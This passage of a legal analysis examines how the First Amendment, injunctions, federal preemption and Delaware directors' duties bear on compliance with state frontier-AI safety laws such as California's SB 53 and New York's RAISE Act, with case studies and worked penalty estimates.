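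The easiest test for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule that lawyers who advertised that losing clients would owe no fee must also disclose that those clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome.

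*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial subject, but said it was not questioning longstanding health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A challenger could argue that catastrophic AI risk is also a controversial subject, while California could compare its transparency reports to product warnings.

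In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The state would publish the reports. The court found that the challenged parts of the law compelled noncommercial speech on politically charged subjects and would probably fail strict scrutiny. But it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

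Another Ninth Circuit decision that year concerned a California law that more closely resembles the frontier laws. It required online services to assess how their products might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine on and mitigate" that risk. It did so even though the assessments would have gone to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential, so confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting rule from strict scrutiny.

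The states' best precedent came a year later in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon required drug makers to report certain price increases to a state agency, along with their costs, profits and reasons for the increase. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to requirements to report to the government only if they compel a political or ideological statement.

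The Supreme Court may overturn *Stolfi*. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that on June 22 the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug makers' appeal, a request it makes in only about a dozen of the thousands of cases it receives each term. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the petition asks whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for a reporting rule that corrects gaps in information about specific products. The Solicitor General, whose office belongs to the AI Litigation Task Force, would write the government's answer.

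The first major ruling on an AI disclosure law came in March 2026, in xAI's challenge to California's training data law. PPC Land reports that the district court treated the required data summary as disclosure directly to the public, which gets strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech.

Judge Jesus Bernal found the required disclosure was probably commercial speech, because the information helps customers choose between models. He applied *Central Hudson* and refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later but had not shown it was likely to.

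xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The state's answer, in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), was that the law covers "classic commercial speech". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a ruling later in 2026, but none appears to have come by early December. Goldberg Segalla describes a parallel First Amendment appeal over California's climate-disclosure laws.

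### Applying the speech cases to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A challenger to the requirement that companies publish frameworks would argue that the states make them write about a contested subject, catastrophic risk, under headings the government chose. The training data ruling might not help the states much, because a business choosing a chatbot has limited reason to care whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Both legislatures' findings mention protecting consumers but focus mainly on public safety. If the court treated the framework as noncommercial speech, the challenger could argue that the state should have collected it confidentially instead of requiring publication.

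The states would answer that a framework describes the company's own safety procedures, much like the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could make companies disclose. A company does not have to agree that catastrophe is likely. It can also redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, as long as it explains the redactions where possible and keeps the full text for five years. But SB 53 requires companies to have these procedures as well as disclose them, so the comparison with *X Corp.* is imperfect. New York requires more detail than California, so a challenger would have more to object to there.

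**Transparency reports.** The basic information in these reports, such as a model's release date and supported languages, is purely factual, and requiring it would probably pass even *Central Hudson*. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and this requirement is the most vulnerable to challenge in either act. It makes a company state publicly what it found about its own product's potential to cause mass harm, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk. This resembles the child safety assessments that the Ninth Circuit rejected.

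California could reply that a summary reports facts about tests that the company ran under its own framework. A court might distinguish factual results, such as "the model answered 40 of 100 questions about virus handling," from judgments, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable." In *Stolfi*, a partly dissenting judge accepted duties to report prices and revenue but objected to making companies explain their pricing strategy. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie disclosures to specific products.

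Confidential incident reports are much easier to defend. A company reporting under SB 53 gives the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Only the explanation of why it qualifies calls for much judgment. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, and a government that may have to respond to an attack clearly needs them. New York's 72-hour deadline doesn't change what a company must say.

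The summaries of risks from internal use also go to the government confidentially, but they require more judgment than an incident report. In California, a late amendment made them confidential rather than public, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025). This probably made them easier to defend under *Stolfi*.

The bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk raise a separate issue, because the government has broad power to punish deceptive marketing but less power to punish false statements in public debate. A chief executive's opinion article on AI risk might have more protection than a sales document, though the good-faith exception reduces the problem.

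Federal appeals in New York cases would go to the Second Circuit, which need not follow the Ninth. The Second Circuit has applied *Zauderer* beyond deceptive advertising. In 2009 it upheld a New York City rule, aimed largely at reducing obesity, that required chain restaurants to post calorie counts. That precedent helps the RAISE Act somewhat, though posting a calorie count takes much less judgment than describing a catastrophic risk.

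Two other constitutional claims look weaker. xAI argued that the training data law was too vague, but Bernal thought its list of required topics was probably clear enough, and a court could reach a similar conclusion about the ten framework topics. A company might also claim that disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation. Drug makers lost that claim against Oregon's law, even though it let the agency publish trade secrets if the public interest required it. The claim would be harder to win against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

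| Provision, from most to least exposed | Main objection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Compelled opinion about the company's own product | Highest |
| Public safety framework | Compelled speech on a contested subject | Substantial |
| Ban on misleading statements about risk | Could reach public debate | Moderate, mainly outside marketing |
| Confidential internal-risk summaries | Compelled opinion to the government | Moderate |
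| New York's registration rule | Barrier to a national market | Low |
| Critical incident reports | Some judgment about what qualifies | Low |
| Basic facts in transparency reports | Compelled speech | Low |
| California's whistleblower protections | Few constitutional objections, since they mainly regulate employment | Lowest |

The order could change if the Supreme Court takes the Oregon case. A ruling that requirements to report to the government are subject to strict scrutiny would make the confidential filing requirements much more vulnerable, but not the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

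### Losing part of a law

A successful challenge would probably invalidate one or two provisions rather than the whole act. Under SB 53's severability clause, if a court invalidates a provision or one application of it, the act's other provisions and applications remain in force. New York's clause limits a ruling to the clause, sentence or section at issue. xAI challenged the training data law only as it applied to xAI. If a similar challenge to SB 53 succeeded, the provision might still be enforceable against other developers.

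A state can lose only part of a law, as California did after *X Corp.* In a 2025 settlement, it agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting provisions, but social media companies still had to post their terms of service. A state can also lose more than it should. In the Oregon case, the trial judge analyzed only the requirement to explain price increases but struck down the whole reporting requirement, finding that Oregon had raised severability too late. The Ninth Circuit later reversed because it found the requirement constitutional.

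If a court struck down the requirements to publish risk summaries in both California and New York, the company whose board meets in December could leave those summaries out of its next transparency report. It would still have to register in New York, keep and follow its safety framework, send both states confidential summaries of internal risks and report serious incidents. California would still require it to share whistleblower disclosures with directors every quarter. The board would therefore need almost the same monitoring system as before.

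A ruling against the duty to publish frameworks would be a larger loss for the states, but developers might still have to keep one. Both acts require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and a court could strike down only the duty to publish, leaving the rest in force, including the penalty for failing to comply. New York's regulator could then try to require companies to send their frameworks to the state, since the act allows it to consider such a rule. Directors would still have to oversee compliance with the framework, though customers and outside researchers might never see it.

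If a court struck down all of SB 53, California could no longer enforce any of its requirements, and shareholders could not base an oversight claim on a continuing duty to comply with it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would remain in force. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, even on identically worded provisions. Only a broad Supreme Court ruling or valid federal preemption would remove the statutory duties in all three states at once.

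## What a company owes while a state law is under threat

A company has to follow a state frontier law until a court order covering the company blocks it or a federal statute displaces it. A pending bill or an executive order does not change this duty. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a state can later collect penalties for violations that happened while a court order temporarily protected the company.

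| Stage | Must the company comply? | Can the state later penalize violations from this period? |
|---|---|---|
| Bill pending in Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Executive order signed | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuit filed | Yes | Yes, with a narrow exception for some reasonable challenges |
| Preliminary injunction granted | Not if the injunction covers the company and the provision | Unsettled for a covered company; yes for others |
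| Injunction reversed | Yes, once the reversal takes effect | Unsettled for the time under the injunction; yes afterwards |
| Preempting statute enacted | Not with the displaced provisions, once the statute is in force | Depends on how Congress words it, for violations before that date |
| Law finally struck down | Not with the provisions the ruling reaches | No, if the ruling binds the court that hears the penalty case |

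### Before a court acts

Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a state law. Minnesota's ban on nude-image tools, for example, took effect five days after xAI sued to stop it.

A state can wait before seeking penalties. New York generally allows three years to sue for a statutory penalty, so its attorney general could sue in late 2029 over an incident report that a developer skipped in January 2027. California's usual limit for penalties owed to the state is one year. Both states pause the limit while a court order prevents them from suing, so a company cannot use an injunction to wait out the deadline.

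### Whom an injunction protects

A developer usually cannot lawfully stop complying with a state law before a court issues a preliminary injunction. Since June 2025, an injunction from a federal court has generally protected only the parties who asked for it.

*Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) reached the U.S. Supreme Court from three suits over President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. In each, a district judge had barred the government from applying the order to anyone in the country. The Court held, by six votes to three, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789. It suspended the injunctions to the extent that they were broader than necessary to give each plaintiff complete relief.

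The case concerned a federal policy, but its reasoning applies equally to state laws because it rests on the general powers of federal courts. The majority also relied on older cases about state and local laws. In one, a man successfully challenged a law that state officials had used to confiscate his alcohol, but the Court refused to extend his injunction to other people in the same position. So if one developer won an injunction against New York's incident reporting rule, its competitors would still have to report incidents within 72 hours.

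A competitor could file its own suit or rely on a trade association that sues for its members. The justices in *CASA* did not decide whether an association's injunction can cover members the complaint does not identify, so a developer would be safer if the complaint named it. The justices left class actions available, but a class must be so large that adding each member to the suit individually would be impractical. A judge might find that there are too few large frontier developers to qualify.

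An injunction won by the Justice Department might reach further. The department would be suing over a state's interference with federal law rather than one company's costs, and could argue that only a full halt to enforcement would give it complete relief. The states that sued in *CASA* made a similar argument about their own losses, and the Court left the lower courts to decide it. State judges are in a different position because their power to issue injunctions comes from state law.

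### When a higher court lifts the injunction

An appeals court's reversal of an injunction normally takes effect about three weeks after the decision, although a stay of the injunction can end the company's protection the same day. The company must comply with the law from then on. It is less clear whether the state can penalize the company for what it did while the injunction was in force.

*Edgar v. MITE Corp* (1982) raised the question of whether a preliminary injunction protects a company from penalties if the state law is later upheld, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide it. Illinois required anyone making certain takeover bids to register the offer with the state 20 days before it took effect. MITE, which wanted to buy an Illinois manufacturer, sued instead of registering. It won a preliminary injunction on February 2, 1979, and published its bid three days later. Illinois intended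 to seek penalties if it won on appeal. The Court struck down the law, so MITE could not be penalized, and the majority said only that the question was not frivolous.

Two justices addressed it and disagreed. John Paul Stevens thought that an injunction restrains state officials only while it lasts. He found nothing in the Constitution or any statute that lets a federal judge excuse a company from a valid state law. In his view, even a final judgment against the law would not protect the company if a higher court later reversed it. A state court might accept the injunction as a defense, but federal law would not require it to.

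Thurgood Marshall, joined by William Brennan, would have presumed that the protection was permanent unless the order said otherwise. He argued that companies would hesitate to test doubtful laws if they might be penalized later, and that the state would lose little by giving up only its claims against one challenger for a limited period. Marshall would still have let the state undo the lasting effects of a violation, for example by breaking up a completed takeover.

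Marshall's rule is fairer to a company that did what a judge allowed, but Stevens has the stronger point about judicial power, and a cautious company would plan for the possibility that he was right. States can also write his view into their statutes, as Texas did in its 2021 abortion law, which denied a defense to anyone who had relied on a court ruling that was later overturned. When a federal judge blocked that law in October 2021, some clinics still did not resume the abortions it banned because they feared later lawsuits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such clause, so a developer could at least argue for Marshall's presumption.

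The developer could also ask the judge to state in the order that the protection is permanent. Marshall thought federal judges could do that, but Stevens disagreed. An agreement with the state, like the one behind the pause in Colorado, is safer.

Which officials the injunction binds also matters. Stevens noted that the order in *MITE* restrained Illinois's secretary of state but not others who could enforce the act. An injunction against New York's attorney general alone might not stop DIGIT from imposing registration fines, and one against California's attorney general might not stop employees from suing under the whistleblower provisions.

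A company under an injunction would be wise to keep recording incidents. If one happened in March and the injunction ended in August, the company would want the date, the facts and its analysis ready to file. Even on Marshall's view, New York could require the company to publish a safety framework as soon as the injunction ended.

### Penalties that build up during a lawsuit

A company that sues but fails to get a preliminary injunction can ask the court to cancel the penalties that build up during the case. Its best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), which concerned laundry prices.

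In 1913, Oklahoma's Corporation Commission declared a laundry company a monopoly and barred it from raising its prices without permission. Costs then rose, and the company wanted a court to decide whether the old prices were unconstitutionally low. Under Oklahoma law, it could get that review only by breaking the order and then appealing its punishment for contempt. The penalty could reach $500 for each day of disobedience, and possibly for each separate overcharge. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that this risk might deter "even the boldest and most confident".

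The Court held that the state could not enforce its prices through penalties that obstructed judicial review in this way. It told the lower court to block the penalties while reviewing the prices. Even if the prices were lawful, the state could not collect penalties for the time the lawsuit was pending, provided the company had reasonable grounds for its challenge.

A frontier developer could not count on the same treatment. It can ask a federal court to declare the RAISE Act invalid without first violating it, so it doesn't face the laundry company's dilemma. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld fines of $100 a day against a paper company that had refused to file reports with the FTC, partly because the company could have asked a court to suspend the fines but didn't. A $1 million penalty is also unlikely to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue from going to court.

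The decision in *Love* also protects only companies that sue. A developer that ignored the RAISE Act while waiting for Congress to preempt it would have no lawsuit during which a court could suspend the penalties.

### Where the state laws yield to federal rules

Both frontier laws contain clauses that yield to federal rules, but none yields to a bill, a proposed rule or a presidential policy. Section 5(e) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which yields to federal preemption, adds little to the Supremacy Clause. A company that stops complying in reliance on section 5(e) is predicting how a court will rule on preemption, and it may be wrong.

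California's constitution forbids state agencies to stop enforcing a statute on the ground that it conflicts with federal law unless an appellate court has found that it does. If a new federal rule appeared to displace SB 53's incident-reporting requirement, the Office of Emergency Services therefore probably could not simply tell developers to stop sending reports.

The option to follow an equivalent federal reporting standard is more useful, but it covers only critical safety incidents. The state's office must first designate the standard, which can come from a law, a regulation or even a guidance document, and the developer must declare its intent to follow the standard. If the standard later becomes too weak to qualify, the office must revoke the designation.

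Each state compares the federal standard with its own, so the same standard could qualify in California and fail in New York. The deadline in the June 2026 House draft would be short enough for California but not New York, while the FRONTIER Act's would be short enough for both. Neither state is known to have designated a federal standard, so developers cannot use the option yet.

The option doesn't cover the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk or New York's registration requirement. Both acts also impose their duties in addition to those under other laws. A developer therefore could not meet New York's requirements just by complying with a similar federal rule, unless the state had designated that rule or Congress had preempted New York's.

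The acts also make a few smaller concessions. A developer may redact published documents where federal law requires it, and neither act counts risks from the federal government's lawful activity as catastrophic risks. California's Department of Technology must consider similar federal thresholds when it recommends updates to SB 53's definitions. Its first assessment is due by January 1, 2027, but a recommendation would not change anyone's duties unless the legislature adopted it.

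### Violations that happened before the law fell

Once a preempting statute takes effect, a developer can stop performing the duties it displaces. The developer may still owe penalties for breaking the state law while that law was valid.

The most favorable precedent for developers is *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964). South Carolina and Arkansas had convicted Black protesters of trespassing for refusing to leave lunch counters that would not serve them. While their appeals were pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gave them a right to be served. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions by five votes to four, although the sit-ins had taken place years before the act. The majority saw no reason to keep punishing people for conduct that Congress had since made a right.

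Legislatures often try to prevent this result with savings statutes, which preserve penalties for violations committed before a law's repeal. Federal law has included a general savings statute since 1871. In *Hamm*, the Court held that the federal statute did not preserve punishment after such a fundamental change, and that the Supremacy Clause overrode any contrary state rule.

New York could distinguish *Hamm* fairly easily if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act. That bill would require developers to report safety incidents to the federal government, so it would not give them a right to keep quiet about those incidents. New York could also cite a 1994 decision in which the Court presumed that new statutes do not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. A moratorium that freed developers from state rules without imposing federal duties would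 be closer to *Hamm*, but a right to build AI with fewer regulatory requirements would still differ considerably from the civil right that the Court protected in 1964.

Congress can settle the question by stating in the statute how it applies to past conduct. In 2005 it barred states from holding car rental companies liable for customers' accidents merely because the companies owned the cars. The bar covered every suit filed on or after the day of enactment, even if the accident had happened earlier. A similar provision in an AI statute would block any penalty a state had not yet sued to collect.

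Without such a sentence, much could depend on the word "enforcing". Enforcing is one of the things the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to do, and one of the things the June draft would have forbidden, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A developer would argue that a penalty suit filed after enactment is enforcement, whatever the date of the violation. New York would argue that Congress meant to end the duty, not to forgive earlier breaches. On the ordinary meaning of the word, the developer has the better argument against new suits.

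State savings statutes matter more if a state repeals its own law. New York's General Construction Law preserves penalties incurred before a repeal. California's equivalent covers only crimes, and the state's courts generally end pending suits that rest entirely on a repealed statute unless the legislature has preserved them. If both states repealed their frontier AI laws under federal pressure, New York could probably still pursue violations committed before the repeal, while California probably could not.

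A final ruling that the state law was unconstitutional, by contrast, means the law was invalid from the start. Stevens wrote in *MITE* that a conflict with federal law nullifies a state law whether or not anyone sues. But California would probably sue for SB 53 penalties in its own courts, which do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on constitutional questions. Developers in every state could be sure of protection only after a broad US Supreme Court ruling. A company that had already paid a penalty under a final judgment would struggle to recover it.

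### An example: six months without the RAISE Act

Suppose a large frontier developer expects Congress to preempt the RAISE Act and ignores the act from January 1, 2027 onward. Three critical safety incidents happen that spring, and the company reports none of them. Congress then passes a preempting statute that takes effect on July 1.

Under the limits that the New York State Legislature set for first and later violations, the maximum for the three missing reports is:

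$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

This assumes that the second missing report counts as a "subsequent" violation even though no court has yet penalized the first. The act does not define the word. If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier penalty, the maximum in a single suit would be $3 million. Some older commentary gives larger figures because the act set penalties of $10 million and $30 million before the 2026 amendment reduced them, as Morrison Foerster explains. Under the original amounts, the same three failures could have cost $70 million.

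The company also never registered. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York Legislature, 2026), the act's registration section, sets a daily fine of $1,000, which could reach $181,000 for the 181 days from January 1 through June 30. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the program's running costs. The incident penalties and the registration fine together total at most $7.181 million, excluding that share.

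If the company ignored the whole act, it could also face penalties of as much as $3 million for not publishing a safety framework and $3 million for not sending one quarterly summary of internal risks. That would bring the total to as much as $13 million, apart from the registration fine. The company might avoid the framework penalty if the framework it publishes for California is detailed enough for New York. Missing the three incident reports would also cost up to $7 million in Illinois and up to $3 million in California.

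What survives after July 1 depends on how far New York has got by then:

- **Final judgment:** The company still owes the money, unless Congress takes the unusual step of canceling it and the courts allow that.
- **Pending suit:** New York has a good argument for continuing if the federal statute doesn't mention past violations. The company would cite *Hamm* and any ban on "enforcing" the state law.
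- **No suit yet:** A ban on enforcement would probably stop the attorney general from suing and DIGIT from levying the registration fine. Without one, New York could probably still seek penalties for January through June.

A temporary ban might only postpone the penalties. The June draft limits the ban to three years, so it would expire on July 1, 2030. New York pauses the deadline for suing while a statute prohibits the suit, so its attorney general could argue that she or a successor had until the spring of 2033 to sue over the incidents. People harmed in the incidents might not have to wait to sue, because the 2026 House proposals would leave general state laws, such as negligence, in place.

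### California's climate-disclosure laws

California's climate-disclosure laws show what can happen when a court blocks only some of the duties a company is preparing for. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in California to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026.

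The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024, largely on First Amendment grounds. For almost two years, the suit did not relieve companies of any obligation. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in August 2025. On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 while it considered the appeal but refused to block SB 253.

The order came 44 days before the SB 261 deadline. After *CASA*, a company outside the business groups could not be sure that the order covered it. The California Air Resources Board, which administers both laws, removed most of that doubt on December 1. It announced that it would not penalize any covered company for missing the January 1 deadline and would set a new date after the appeal if the law survived. It also opened a public docket where companies could post their reports voluntarily.

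Companies still had to prepare for SB 253. The board planned to collect the first emissions reports on August 10, 2026. It had announced in December 2024 that it would not penalize incomplete reports in the first year if companies made a good-faith effort to comply. A company that stopped work on both laws in November, thinking both were blocked, would have neglected SB 253, which carries penalties of up to $500,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for the blocked law. A developer could make the same mistake if a court blocked SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries but not its requirement to report incidents.

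### The Corporate Transparency Act

The litigation over the Corporate Transparency Act shows how quickly an obligation can disappear and return, although preemption was not at issue because the Act is a federal law. Congress passed it in January 2021 to make it harder for criminals to hide behind anonymous companies. It required an estimated 32 million companies, most of them small, to tell the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, who owned or controlled them. Companies that existed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025 to report.

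| Date | What happened | What the Treasury told companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2024 | An Alabama judge ruled the act unconstitutional and protected only the plaintiffs | Everyone else must file |
| December 3, 2024 | A Texas judge blocked the act nationwide | Filing is voluntary |
| December 23, 2024 | An appeals court suspended the Texas injunction | File, in most cases by January 13 |
| December 26, 2024 | Another panel of the same court restored the injunction | Filing is voluntary |
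| January 23, 2025 | The Supreme Court suspended the injunction | Filing is still voluntary, because of an order in a second Texas case |
| February 18, 2025 | The judge in the second case suspended his order | File, in most cases by March 21 |
| March 2, 2025 | The Treasury changed its policy | No penalties for US citizens or domestic companies |
| March 21, 2025 | FinCEN issued a new rule | Only foreign companies must file |

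A company that had stopped collecting information on December 3 learned just before Christmas that it had three weeks to finish. Three days later it again had no deadline. A company with its form ready could wait at little risk, because it could file within a day if the order changed. The nationwide Texas injunction predates *CASA*, and a judge today would probably have to limit a similar injunction to the companies that sued.

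Waiting turned out not to hurt domestic companies, because the Treasury, which enforced the act, decided to stop applying it to them. The Trump administration has no such control over the RAISE Act, because it cannot order New York's attorney general to stop enforcing a state statute.

The RAISE Act would also leave less time to restart compliance. FinCEN gave companies about three weeks in December 2024 and a month in February 2025 to file a single form. If a serious incident happened the day after a court lifted an injunction against the RAISE Act, the developer would have to recognize it, decide whether it qualified, and report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it did.

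## How legal uncertainty bears on directors' good faith

A developer that ignores the RAISE Act in January 2027 breaks the law even if Congress preempts the act that July. But its directors are liable to the company only if they acted in bad faith, which depends on what they knew and intended. Their doubt about whether the act would survive might therefore protect them, even though it doesn't excuse the company.

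Directors may doubt that a state law is valid now, for example because counsel has told them that a provision violates the First Amendment. Or they may accept that it is valid now but expect Congress to preempt it soon. Only the first kind of doubt can show that they did not knowingly break the law, because directors who expect later preemption accept that the law applies until then.

No Delaware court is known to have decided whether either doubt protects directors whose company disregarded a state law. The closest guidance comes from cases about coal mining and opioids, industries where companies had argued with their regulators for years.

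### What doubt does to each kind of claim

The claim for deliberate lawbreaking is named after Massey Energy, a coal company. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty to willful safety violations over a 2006 fire that killed two miners, and had agreed to pay $20 million over 4,500 alleged violations of its water permits. Its chief executive believed he knew more about mine safety than the federal inspectors. In 2009 the company contested 34% of its alleged safety violations, compared with an industry average of 27%.

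In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), then-Vice Chancellor Leo Strine thought shareholders had probably alleged enough to show that Massey's leaders knowingly sought profit by violating the law. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply. This is the closest Delaware case law comes to answering the question about preemption. A developer lobbying Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act is also trying to change the law, so under Strine's rule its directors must try in good faith to make it comply with existing state law in the meantime.

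The passage has limits as a precedent. Strine wrote it when he refused to block Massey's sale to a rival, and no Delaware court ever tried the claims against the directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed those claims in 2017, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, because the shareholders had lost standing to sue when the sale went through.

In *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton* (2023), a case about Walmart's opioid sales, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster thought that this claim differs from the two kinds of oversight claim in degree rather than in kind. In each, the court looks at what directors did and failed to do over a long period and asks whether it can infer bad faith. But legal uncertainty affects the three claims differently.

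| Claim | If directors doubt the law is valid now | If they expect later preemption |
|---|---|---|
| They built no monitoring system | Little help, because other laws and provisions still need monitoring | No help |
| They ignored red flags | Some help, if they looked into the warning and acted on their doubt | No help |
| They knowingly broke the law | Could defeat the claim, though no court has decided | Hurts them, because it shows they knew the law applied |

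A board needs a monitoring system more when the law is unstable. Without regular reports, directors would not learn, for example, that a court had blocked the duty to publish risk summaries but left the duty to report incidents in force. Laster accepts that directors have limited time and may reasonably leave a minor risk unmonitored. That decision becomes hard to defend once the risk becomes a central compliance matter. For an independent AI lab, this happened by January 2026 at the latest, when SB 53 took effect.

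Once directors know of a red flag, their good faith depends on how they respond. Suppose New York's attorney general writes to ask why a developer has not registered. The directors could order the company to register, ask counsel whether the act covers it, or go to court. Delaware judges generally protect such a choice even if it turns out badly, as in a 2016 case about the chip maker Qualcomm, whose directors faced antitrust investigations. Ignoring the letter because the act may not last is much closer to conscious disregard.

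Courts disagree about how serious a warning must be to count as a red flag. In a 2016 case about a large bank, directors knew of six grand jury subpoenas and a poor rating for the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. The Court of Chancery called these "yellow flags of caution" and dismissed the suit. In 2019 it dismissed a suit over the retailer J.C. Penney's price advertising, which involved a California consumer-protection statute that two California courts had read differently. But it noted that a settlement or a regulator's warning can show that directors knew of a violation even if nobody has found the company liable. A board takes a considerable risk if it waits for a final ruling before treating a letter from New York as a red flag.

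### Legal risk and illegality

The strictest position is that a state law binds the board fully until Congress or a court displaces it. Besides *Massey*, its best support is *Loyalty's Core Demand* (2010), by Strine and three co-authors. They call a director who knowingly causes unlawful acts disloyal "in the most fundamental of senses". Their argument is that Delaware charters companies only for lawful business, so shareholders cannot authorize directors to break the law on their behalf.

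Elizabeth Pollman's *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) treats the duty of good faith as a way for corporate law to recognize society's interest in companies obeying the law, although courts rarely hold directors liable. If that is right, directors cannot defend themselves by showing that ignoring the RAISE Act was worth the risk for shareholders.

The case of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen shows that a company's duty to comply can continue while it lobbies to change the law. Federal rules required the company to report suspicious opioid orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). From 2014 to 2016, it spent $3.8 million lobbying for a law that, according to its shareholders, made it much harder for the DEA to freeze shipments. Congress passed the law in 2016. The company's reports of suspicious orders fell from 14,003 in 2014 to 139 in 2016, out of 24 million orders.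 The lobbying was legal, but the duty to report remained, and the shareholders' suit over the missing reports went ahead.

Others would let directors match their compliance effort to the law's chances of survival. They can point to *Caremark*, which leaves the details of a monitoring system to the board's business judgment. Directors also routinely take legal risks, and a company that spends $5 million complying with a law that ceases to apply after six months has arguably wasted most of it.

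In *Walton*, Laster distinguishes legal risk from illegality with two imaginary conversations. In the first, the lawyers tell directors that they believe a project is lawful, though a regulator might disagree. The directors may go ahead, and a court will not second-guess them. In the second, the lawyers say that the company is breaking the law, but that the regulator is too understaffed to do much and would probably settle cheaply. Directors who go ahead on that advice act in bad faith.

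Advice that "the RAISE Act applies to us, but Congress will probably preempt it before New York sues" belongs with the second conversation, because it predicts that the company will get away with a violation. Delaware law does not let directors decide whether to comply on that basis, even if the prediction is sound and waiting has the higher expected value.

*Walton* shows that underfunding can count as a decision to break the law. In February 2011 Walmart entered a settlement with the DEA that required it to improve its controls on opioid prescriptions. The settlement ran for four years from that March. By January 2012, two board committees had received a memo showing that the work was behind schedule and implying that Walmart would not comply until 2017, two years after the settlement ended. One project had stalled because Walmart had bought too little database capacity. Laster inferred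 that directors knew the company would miss its obligations and chose not to spend more. He let the claims over the DEA settlement and the pharmacies proceed, but dismissed those over Walmart's role as a distributor. The case settled for $123 million in December 2024, according to Berman Tabacco (2025), a law firm for the shareholders.

The odds of preemption can still affect how a board chooses to comply. It could hire outside lawyers for New York filings instead of permanent staff, rent reporting software for a year instead of building its own, or wait to choose the auditor that Illinois will require from 2028. All of these choices leave the company in compliance today. But a board that gives the New York work so little money that it knows the company will miss the 72-hour deadline is accepting noncompliance, not just adjusting its effort.

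### Relying on a lawyer's opinion

Directors may argue that they declined to follow a provision because they had a careful legal opinion that it was invalid. This argument falls between the positions above and is the hardest to assess.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. In a 2000 case about the severance pay of Disney's former president, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to overcome this protection, such as showing that the directors did not actually rely on the expert or that they missed an issue so obvious that the expert's advice could not excuse them.

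The argument that section 141(e) applies here is fairly strong. A claim for deliberate lawbreaking requires directors to know that the company is acting unlawfully, and directors who believe a provision is void lack that knowledge. The original *Caremark* directors benefited from similar advice, because experts had told them that the payments to doctors were contestable but lawful. A state cannot enforce an unconstitutional provision, so counsel who calls a provision invalid is describing the company's legal position rather than predicting whether the state will enforce it.

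However, if any favorable memo were enough to show good faith, a company could avoid complying with almost any law by shopping for a lawyer. A better way to test a state law is to comply and ask a court to declare the provision invalid. No Delaware court is known to have ruled on directors who withheld compliance because counsel considered a statute unconstitutional or preempted. Such directors would probably have a good defense if they sincerely relied on a competent opinion about one doubtful provision, but that defense would be much weaker if they withheld compliance with a whole act.

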